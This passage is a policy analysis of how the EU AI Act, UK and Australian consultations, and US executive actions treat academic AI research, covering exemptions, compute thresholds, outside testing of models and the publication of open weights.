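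### Research with commercial partners

"Sole purpose" is the hardest phrase to apply in Article 2(6) because, as with other exemptions based on purpose, it requires proof of intent. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* points out that it can be difficult to prove what a project's founders originally intended.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly, as covering a model only if research is the sole purpose both when it is developed and when it is put to use. Suppose a university and a drug company build a model that predicts side effects. The university wants to publish papers, and the company wants to decide which drugs to develop. On this reading, their model does not qualify for the exemption.

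Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which gets only the exemption for work before release. The Act defines neither term, and other EU laws suggest different definitions. The EU's chemicals regulation, which Pistillo finds a helpful comparison, limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scientific development "related to product development" as a separate category. EU data protection law, by contrast, calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that expressly includes applied and privately funded work.

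The drug company's money would therefore be no obstacle under the data protection approach, but its plans for a product might be under the chemicals approach. The chemicals approach fits the AI Act better because both laws contrast science with product development. But the Act has nothing like the one-tonne limit, so the partners have no simple way to tell whether their work counts as science or product development.

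The partners can rely on Article 2(8) while they are developing the model. Difficulties begin when the company uses the model, even if it never sells it. The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once someone uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, which has most of the legal duties. A university that coordinates a project with companies could therefore become responsible for a model that mainly its partners use, so it has good reason to settle who is responsible in the contract.

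Article 2(6) also does not exempt an ordinary commercial system just because a researcher uses it. If a historian uses a chatbot to transcribe letters, the chatbot's provider still has the same duties.

### Publishing a model

Article 2(6) gives the least certainty about publication, which is how open research normally ends. Pistillo cites a 2023 argument by Hacker and colleagues that releasing a model publicly probably ends the exemption, because research is unlikely to be the release's only purpose. Anyone can download the weights and build a product with them, whatever the university intended.

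The European Commission lists the first upload of a general-purpose model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. The party that developed and uploaded the model is the provider, not the company that hosts the repository.

A university could make two arguments in reply. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A laboratory that posts weights alongside a paper, with no product or paying customers, can plausibly deny that this is commercial activity. The Commission's examples do not address that case, and the Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment.

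The other argument rests on recital 109, under which people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply with the duties on general-purpose models. The recital does not require research to be the sole purpose. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so Pistillo doubts that this one can widen Article 2(6). The first argument seems stronger because it relies on the Act's own definition. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

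A research-only licence would help a university show that it published a model solely for science. But if that argument failed, the licence would disqualify the model from the open-source exemption, and the university would have to produce the full documentation. A licence that allows any use secures the exemption but weakens the claim that the model exists only for research. Most laboratories would probably be safer with the open licence, because the remaining duties are fairly light and the sole-purpose argument is uncertain.

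### Testing in the real world

The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from that exemption. A university team that has trained software to read chest X-rays, for example, can test it on archived images without having to comply with the Act. If the team gives the software to doctors in an emergency department to see whether their diagnoses improve, it is testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's rules on such tests may apply.

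The sentence on real-world testing in Article 2(8) refers only to "that exclusion", and Article 2(6) has no equivalent. Read literally, Article 2(6) could exempt a purely scientific system even during a field test. A careful hospital would not rely on this reading, because software that influences a patient's treatment arguably has a purpose besides science. Medical law, data protection law and the ethical standards of research still apply to systems exempt from the AI Act.

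### The presumption above 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties apply even if the model is released under an open-source licence.

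A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The provider can argue that the model is exceptionally harmless, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, and the duties continue while it considers the case. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

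Unlike California's officials, the Commission can change the threshold itself, through secondary legislation. Its present figure is also the one that Anthropic now recommends.

The Commission's method for counting operations is fairly favorable to researchers. It leaves out evaluations, red teaming, failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory projects that only show how to train more efficiently. If a group trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, it does not have to count the training of the large model. But it must count the computation it uses to generate private synthetic data, including the samples it discards.

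### What changed in the Commission's guidelines

Academics were much more likely to be affected by a lower threshold, which decides whether a model is general-purpose. The Act gives no number for this, so the Commission had to propose one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) from 22 April to 22 May 2025, inviting comments from companies, academics, civil society and others. It suggested presuming that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training used more than 10^22 operations.

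The final guidelines of 18 July raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23 operations. A model whose training used more than that probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only an indicator, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation its training took.

The reason for the change appears in a footnote. Academic groups or research non-profits had trained several of the AI Office's reference examples purely for research. The European Commission judged these models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope" and removed them. This is an unusually clear case of officials moving a threshold with academics in mind. But the footnote does not identify who raised the point, and the Commission had also taken advice from member states and a pool of experts.

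The rule for people who modify a model also changed. In April, the AI Office proposed that anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations to modify a general-purpose model, and then released it, should become its provider. Under the final guidelines, a modifier probably becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The limit became relative because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one, so a fixed limit would have penalised people who work with large models.

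Three models from earlier sections show the effect:

| Model | April 2025 proposal | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch with 8.4 × 10^22 operations | Presumed general-purpose | Below the line |
| 1 trillion parameters, fine-tuned with 6 × 10^21 operations | Group presumed to be a provider | Group is not a provider |
| Evo 2, trained with 2.2 × 10^24 operations | Not presumed general-purpose | Probably not general-purpose |

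The consultation version would have covered the first two groups if they had released their models, but the final version covers neither. Neither version covers Evo 2, because it generates DNA sequences rather than language or pictures. President Biden's executive order took the opposite approach, setting a lower threshold for biological models than for others. Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so a dangerous but specialised biological model would avoid the systemic-risk duties whatever its size.

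### A university model that a company fine-tunes

Suppose that a European university trains a 7-billion-parameter language model on 4 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.68 × 10^23 operations.

The university publishes the weights on a public repository, and a company fine-tunes the model to screen job applications.

1. During training, the university has no duties under the Act, because Article 2(8) covers the work.
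2. The finished model generates text and exceeds 10^23 operations, so it is probably general-purpose.
3. When the university uploads the weights, it probably becomes a provider, unless it can show that it was not engaged in a commercial activity or that Article 2(6) still applies. Under a fully open licence, it needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It must also describe the model's design and explain how to use it, which a good paper would do anyway.
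4. The company trains the model on another 1 billion tokens. This takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or 0.025 per cent of the original training. The limit is a third of the original, 5.6 × 10^22, so the company does not become the provider of a new model.
5. The company then sells its screening tool. The tool is a system, and the company is its provider. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the heavier duties for such systems will fall on the company, not on the university.

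To cross the one-third limit, the company would have to train the model on about 1.33 trillion more tokens. If it used 2 trillion, it would become the provider of the modified model, but would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. The university would not be responsible for those changes.

SB 1047, a bill vetoed by California's governor, would have made original developers more responsible for versions of their models made by other people. The EU's approach is easier for universities because they can publish a model without predicting every use of it. It also leaves a gap, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute and so not become a provider. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the one-third threshold, but expects it to matter more in future.

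### How experts wrote the code of practice

The Act states the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The AI Office began with a consultation in the summer of 2024, which drew almost 430 submissions. It then opened the drafting to anyone with relevant expertise. The office says more than 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society, academia and elsewhere contributed.

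They worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk identification, technical ways to reduce risks, and governance inside companies. Most of the chairs were academics. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, led the group on technical measures. Rishi Bommasani, who had written to NTIA about open models and later worked on California's report, was a vice-chair of the first group.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The AI Office expected the final code in May or June, but the experts submitted it on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is meant for providers of models with systemic risk, though others may sign it.

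Companies that do not sign must explain how they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their methods with the code, and can expect more requests for information. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company can also sign only part of the code, as xAI did with the chapter on safety and security, but it must then show by other means that it meets the duties in the chapters it left out.

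### Two provisions on outside testing

Few academics will ever train a model that falls under the safety chapter. The chapter matters to them mainly because it affects whether they can test the company models it covers.

The first draft called in general terms for independent experts to assess a model's risks throughout its life. By March 2025, this had become a commitment to obtain an outside assessment before release, with exceptions. The final code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as running their own tests. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company started looking for evaluators early and could not find any who were qualified.

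The exception for companies that search for a qualified outside evaluator and fail to find one may be important in the early years. The European Commission said in its guidelines that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators might use inconsistent methods. It said it would consider this in enforcement and might help to develop a common approach. Until there is one, companies have considerable freedom to decide who is qualified, and a university group with an unusual method may find it hard to be accepted.

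The other provision concerns access after release. The March draft proposed research programmes that would let outsiders study a model through a company's online service, with a legal and technical safe harbour. The final code calls for companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This access includes any versions with the fewest safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

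The final code also tells companies not to retaliate against these evaluators in court or by technical means such as closing their accounts. In return, the evaluators must, among other things, leave users' confidential data alone and respect the company's policy on disclosing flaws. This is close to the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues had asked US companies to adopt a year earlier, and it goes further than anything researchers obtained from the US Copyright Office. But it protects evaluators given access by a company under its own published criteria, so a doctoral student who finds a fault through an ordinary account may have no protection.

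Both provisions therefore survived the drafting and became more specific, while companies kept some control over who does the testing.

### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that model companies had better access to the drafting than everyone else, and that this had helped the companies weaken the code. The companies attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups and other participants mostly took part in large online meetings, where they submitted written questions and voted for the ones they wanted answered.

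The Commission had announced the workshops before drafting began. It justified them by saying that the code was addressed mainly to these companies, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

That is a better defense against a charge of secrecy than against one of unequal influence. The chairs did need to know whether companies could carry out the code's measures, and a meeting is a good way to find out. But a company that can explain its objection in conversation, and respond when a chair doubts it, has an advantage over a university group whose question is one of hundreds. Separate workshops for academic evaluators would have been a reasonable way to offset this advantage, especially on outside testing, where the companies had an interest in keeping control.

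It is harder to show that this access changed the text. The drafts show what the chairs changed, but several kinds of participants often wanted the same change, and the chairs did not attribute each change to a submission. Academics also had influence that the complaint does not account for, because they led most of the groups.

### The amendments of July 2026

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 2(12). They postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Several other changes affect research.

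The first opens real-world testing to more developers. The Act already let providers test certain high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox, subject to safeguards. The amendment extends this to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The team with the X-ray software may benefit if it intends to become the software's provider, though it must still follow the separate laws on testing medical devices.

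Legislators also made it easier to look for bias. Testing whether a system treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases. The amended version extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, under the same safeguards. The permission is still written for people who supply or use AI, so academics who audit somebody else's system may need another legal basis.

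A new prohibition bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not apply to prohibited practices, so a university that released an image generator with no safeguards could break the law.

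The European Parliament and Council tried to limit the effect on research. Developers may still build general image generation capabilities. When officials judge whether a provider's response to misuse is reasonable, they should consider how the system was released, including whether it is open source. The ban on abuse material also should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check a system's compliance, where national law provides a defence. This addresses a risk of prosecution that company safe harbours cannot remove, but a tester's protection will depend on the country.

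### What people asked for in the 2026 consultations

The Commission consulted repeatedly in 2026 on how to apply the Act. Its consultation on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems opened on 19 May and was due to close on 23 June. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) later gave 23 July as the deadline. Researchers had reason to take part because this classification determines whether an open-source system keeps its exemption.

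Stakeholders also wanted clearer guidance on applying the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially in pre-clinical research and product development, according to the Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In these areas, universities and companies often work together, and the line between science and product development is least clear. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. Guidance could settle many ordinary cases without changing the law, for example by clarifying whether a free upload by a university is a commercial activity.

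The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its recall, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. That month, the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, as one of its two co-chairs.

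A consultation in March and April covered how the Commission should conduct proceedings. A later one covered a draft about AI systems, over which the July amendments had widened the AI Office's powers. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, broadly supported the draft's time limits for bringing cases and its safeguards on who can see the Commission's files. It asked for equal treatment on procedural deadlines and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

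That last request matters to independent testers. The Act gives businesses that build on a general-purpose model an explicit right to complain about its provider, but outside researchers who discover a fault must either approach the Commission as informants or persuade the scientific panel to issue an alert. If the company under investigation could identify them from the file, it might close their accounts or refuse to work with them again, so those who depend on its cooperation would have a strong reason not to report faults.

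## Consultations in the United Kingdom and Australia

The British and Australian governments both consulted on AI regulation in 2023, and by early 2024 both had said they expected to need some binding rules. Neither had passed a general AI law by the end of 2025. British researchers have since responded to further consultations, while ministers and Parliament have argued over whether to legislate.

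### The British white paper

In its white paper of March 2023, the UK government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and finance, which would apply five common principles in their own fields. People had 12 weeks to comment, and just over 400 sent written responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied in February 2024, more than seven months after the deadline, although government guidance is to respond within 12 weeks.

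In the foreword to DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the minister Michelle Donelan wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the approach, along with start-ups and many academics and civil society groups. The companies' support is unsurprising because the white paper put no new legal duties on them.

DSIT was less sure that existing regulators could deal with highly capable general-purpose models. A financial regulator sees such a model only when a bank uses it, but the same model may also be used in hospitals and schools. DSIT therefore made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop these models, and suggested identifying the models by training compute and capability tests. It gave no date for legislation, saying the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", because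 acting before it understood the risks could sacrifice benefits and leave it less able to adapt.

The glossary defines an AI developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models, so the term includes a doctoral student who fine-tunes one. But DSIT aimed its proposed duties at a smaller group, organisations that invest heavily in designing, building and pre-training the most capable models. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. If an eventual law kept the narrower definition, the student would fall outside it without needing a research exemption.

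DSIT accepted that openness in AI had generally helped innovation and accountability and was critical to scientific progress. It also saw growing agreement that developers should explore testing the most powerful systems before release, including those they planned to release openly. NTIA reached a similar position in the United States five months later. DSIT did not settle the difficult question of what should happen if a model fails the test.

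A House of Lords committee reported on large language models in the same month. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that favoured them, and the committee wanted the government to treat both sides' arguments with care. The committee also asked for safeguards at DSIT and the AI Safety Institute against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

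### Who should carry the duties

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and promised legislation on the most powerful models, but did not introduce a bill for them. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in a written answer that rules for nearly all AI should apply at the point of use.

Regulation at the point of use suits people who publish models. If a hospital uses a university's open model to sort X-rays, this approach puts most of the responsibility on the hospital, which knows its patients and can stop using the software.

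Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to the same arrangement in September 2026. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the law "patchy and confused" and complained that powerful technology companies could pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm.

The committee had large companies in mind, but a university that publishes a model is also a developer whose work others deploy. Applied literally, the committee's principle would treat the university differently from a company that runs its model as a service, because only the company can cut off people who misuse the model. The danger for open research is that a drafter replaces "whoever is best able to prevent harm" with "the developer", which is simpler to write but would cover both.

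### How academics answered on the AI Growth Lab

Ministers have also looked for ways to loosen rules. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit AI and gave the AI Growth Lab as one alternative. The lab would be a regulatory sandbox for the whole economy, in which officials would temporarily relax some rules.

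Responsible AI UK (2026), a UK-wide network of researchers, replied to DSIT's call for evidence on the proposed lab. It invited the lead researchers and co-investigators on every project it funds to contribute, then combined their answers into a single response with eight recommendations. The response reported that contributors disagreed about whether the lab would make AI easier to develop or adopt, with some expecting no effect and others a modest improvement.

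One recommendation was to let university researchers take part and to explicitly mention researcher-led start-ups. Otherwise, a company could get permission for an experiment that an academic with the same idea could not lawfully run.

But the researchers asked the government never to suspend laws on human rights, equality, workers, consumers, data protection principles, the environment or intellectual property. Keeping intellectual property law in force may make it harder for academics to build models, because the lab could have helped them obtain training data by relaxing copyright rules in a supervised trial.

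Responsible AI UK thought that many supposed legal barriers were misunderstandings. For example, UK data protection law does not cover truly anonymous data, yet organisations often treat such data as personal and refuse public access to it, which can affect anyone who needs it for research. Suspending the law would not help, because the law does not restrict this data. The network recommended advice centres and hotlines, which could correct the mistake without removing anyone's protection.

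The network thought that covering the whole economy with a common set of requirements would stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient regulator. But it also thought the regulators would have to agree on entry criteria, testing and monitoring before any trial could start, which might take longer than setting up a sandbox under a single regulator. It noted that the proposal gave no role to the people on whom the products would be tested, although they might lose some protection during a trial. The network wanted these people to help assess the risks from the beginning, and it warned ministers not to use a successful trial as a reason to change the law with less parliamentary scrutiny.

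Answering collectively saves academics a lot of work, since someone with one relevant finding can contribute it without answering a long list of questions. It also gives officials a response that cites the research literature. But a combined response makes it hard to tell how many researchers hold a particular view, or whether those researchers would use the sandbox themselves.

### The minister's case against a bill

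Pressure for a law on frontier AI grew in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and reports emerged that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Narayan, by then the minister for AI, said at Labour's party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

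Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

The copyright half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue them, but that is not a ban on training, and such use is unlikely to be a crime. British copyright law also has little effect on models trained elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

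The argument is weaker still for universities. Since 2014, British law has let people copy works they can lawfully access for computational analysis, solely for non-commercial research. Because this exemption is based on purpose, it is unclear how it applies to publication, as with other such exemptions. But it means that copyright law restricts companies more than academics, regardless of how dangerous a model is.

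### A late amendment to the cyber security bill

Narayan was more willing to add to a bill already before Parliament. Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal with AI. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The government wanted to know more about AI incidents and near misses, including cases in which people lose control of a system. It would discuss proposals with members of Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

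The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, a week later. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Once Parliament has granted a power, respondents to a consultation can influence how officials use it but can no longer argue that it should not exist.

Smith (2026), who opposed the amendment, wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, when a single day's debate was likely to be the only real chance to examine it.

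Smith thought the clause could apply to open models. If an energy company used an open-weight model or built on one, both the model and its developer might count as critical suppliers. If the model came from a university, the company could download the weights for free and might alter them, all without telling the university. The university could then face an order to test a system it has never seen. Officials could prevent this by limiting the power to suppliers that have a contract with the essential service. University researchers would have good reason to ask for this limit, but the announced consultation is with industry.

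### The Commons report on AI safety

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further than either minister. It opened an inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to them, followed by the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). None of the three panels was for academics or independent testers.

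Members agreed their first report four weeks later, drawing also on evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and work. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, they observed that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They identified ten gaps:

1. no definition of unacceptable harms or of how much risk is tolerable
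2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and use inside companies before release
5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or stop deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. poor arrangements for liability and compensation
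10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee made recommendations on each gap but did not think any single approach would be enough. It proposed that the government combine targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention.

The eighth gap concerns open research most directly, because publishing weights is the clearest example of an irreversible release. The committee was particularly worried about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and "difficult to control once released". It also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, open and closed.

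A British law could stop a university in Edinburgh from posting its model weights, but people in Britain could still download a stronger model from a company in China. The university would lose the ability to share its work, and the public would gain very little safety. Parliament could also restrict the use of foreign open models, but many academics use them for research. An international convention makes more sense than a domestic ban because it could bind the countries whose companies publish the most capable weights.

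Controls on internal training, the fourth gap, would end the freedom that the EU gives developers before release. They would affect universities only if the law covered small training runs, so a compute or size threshold would matter as much as the duty itself. The proposed duty to prevent harm could do more damage if it made the publisher of a model responsible for what other people did with it, which was one of the main objections to SB 1047 in California.

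Other items on the list could help researchers. The AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this guarantees neither early access to new models nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Independent verification could create work for university testers, unless the government reserves it for its own institute. The committee also hoped Britain could export such testing services.

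Alongside the report, the committee published a call for evidence on the UK's role in securing a global convention during its 2027 G20 presidency. Academics can comment again, this time on international policy, but the committee has already made its domestic recommendations. The government should reply to the report by mid-January 2027 under the usual two-month target.

### Would a law cost Britain access to models?

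On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea of a frontier AI law. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The fear was that American companies would respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in the country.

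Some evidence supports Reynolds. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU's AI Act may explain some of the difference. But Britain has no frontier AI law, so companies evidently hold models back for other reasons too.

Voluntary access is not secure either. A law might provoke companies into withdrawing access, but without one they can withdraw it whenever they like. In the October statement, Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute to models before release. The government succeeded, and the institute was testing the latest models. But the need for weeks of negotiation suggests that the access was not safe,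 which is the committee's point.

This argument is about the government's own testers. University researchers who test closed models do not have the institute's early access, so they would lose less than the institute if companies reacted badly to a law, but they would still lose a lot if companies stopped offering the models in Britain.

### Australia's proposed guardrails

Australia came closer to a general law. In June 2023 its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and took comments for about nine weeks. It received more than 500 submissions and held roundtables and an online town hall. In its interim response of January 2024, the government concluded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It promised to consider compulsory safeguards for high-risk uses and to leave low-risk uses largely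 alone.

In September 2024 the department then proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and an assessment of whether the developer had complied. People had four weeks to comment, less than half the time allowed for the first paper, although the second paper contained the detail a university would need to work out whether the rules applied to it.

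The guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses of AI and to general-purpose models, which the department defined as models that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes. A language model of 7 billion parameters fits that definition as well as a frontier model does. The department recognized this problem and asked how to identify which general-purpose models were high-risk, for instance by training compute or on the advice of a scientific panel. This was probably the most important question in the paper for academics, because a compute threshold like those in California or the EU would have exempted almost all of them, while the definition alone could have required a laboratory to produce a compliance assessment for a model it had posted alongside an article.

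The department also asked whether to put the guardrails into existing laws, a new framework law or a single AI act. The government eventually chose none of these. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws, amended if necessary, could deal with the risks. The National AI Plan of December 2025 similarly relied on existing laws and regulators, and it funded an AI safety institute to test models and advise the regulators.

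The guardrails therefore did not apply to Australian academics or to the largest AI companies. The government dropped its proposal for general AI regulation without settling how it should apply to research, so a later government that revives the proposal will have to decide which general-purpose models count as high-risk.

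## The US AI Action Plan and the unpublished 2026 review framework

Australia's government published detailed rules, took comments on them and then dropped them. The US government, by contrast, completed a framework for reviewing powerful AI models in August 2026 without publishing it. Eighteen months earlier, the same administration had invited public comments on what its AI policy should contain.

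### The 2025 request for information

Three days after revoking Biden's executive order, President Trump signed another that called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information on 6 February 2025, with responses due by 15 March. OSTP asked for concrete policy ideas and suggested topics, including open-source development, research and regulation, but did not provide a draft plan.

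About 10,000 comments arrived, roughly 30 times as many as NTIA had received on open model weights. Many came from individuals, including artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work without permission. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, later built a searchable database of organisations' recommendations. It is a good guide to what organisations wanted, but not to the views of commenters as a whole.

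The leading companies wanted different things. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to keep training on copyrighted material. Anthropic focused on testing models for national security risks and tighter export controls on chips. Google wanted sustained federal funding for basic research, and more computing power and data for scientists. Meta and Hugging Face argued for open models.

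Scholars at Stanford University urged the government to treat open innovation as a national advantage and to invest in academic science. Civil society groups split much as they had over NTIA's request. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, favoured public support for open-source AI, while the Future of Life Institute wanted mandatory off-switches for advanced systems. Publishers of open weights had opposed a similar requirement in SB 1047.

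The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave supporters of openness most of what they had asked for. It described open models as essential to academic research, because rigorous experiments often require access to a model's weights and training data, and it left the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It also proposed to:

- widen researchers' access to computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme for academics
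- fund work on interpretability and on controlling AI systems
- have the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, as Anthropic had wanted

The plan had no funding of its own, and that spring the White House had asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which runs the pilot, by more than half. OSTP did not publish a reply to the comments, so it is impossible to tell whether researchers persuaded officials or told them what they already believed.

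### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mainly about AI that can find and exploit flaws in software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process would measure models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Those partners would also get the model before the public, so public release might come more than 30 days after the government gets access.

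Companies influenced the order in private. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted reports that the White House had edited the order in response to industry concerns. The final order allowed 30 days, a more specific concession than any that can be traced to the 10,000 comments of 2025.

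The part of the order on frontier models mentions researchers once, where it lets officials share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The officials alone decide when sharing is appropriate.

Another part of the order may affect independent testers. It directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws that include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The order creates no new offence and makes no exception for good-faith research. Testers have little to fear if they stay on systems that the owner has agreed to open, but they now have more reason to worry about prosecution if their AI agent accidentally accesses someone else's server.

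### What the companies saw on 4 August

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and presented it three days later at the White House to invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Outsiders know about it only through people who attended or heard about the meeting.

The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, but it does not clearly define either condition. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, and that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, and would keep each model in a high-security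 environment and log who used it.

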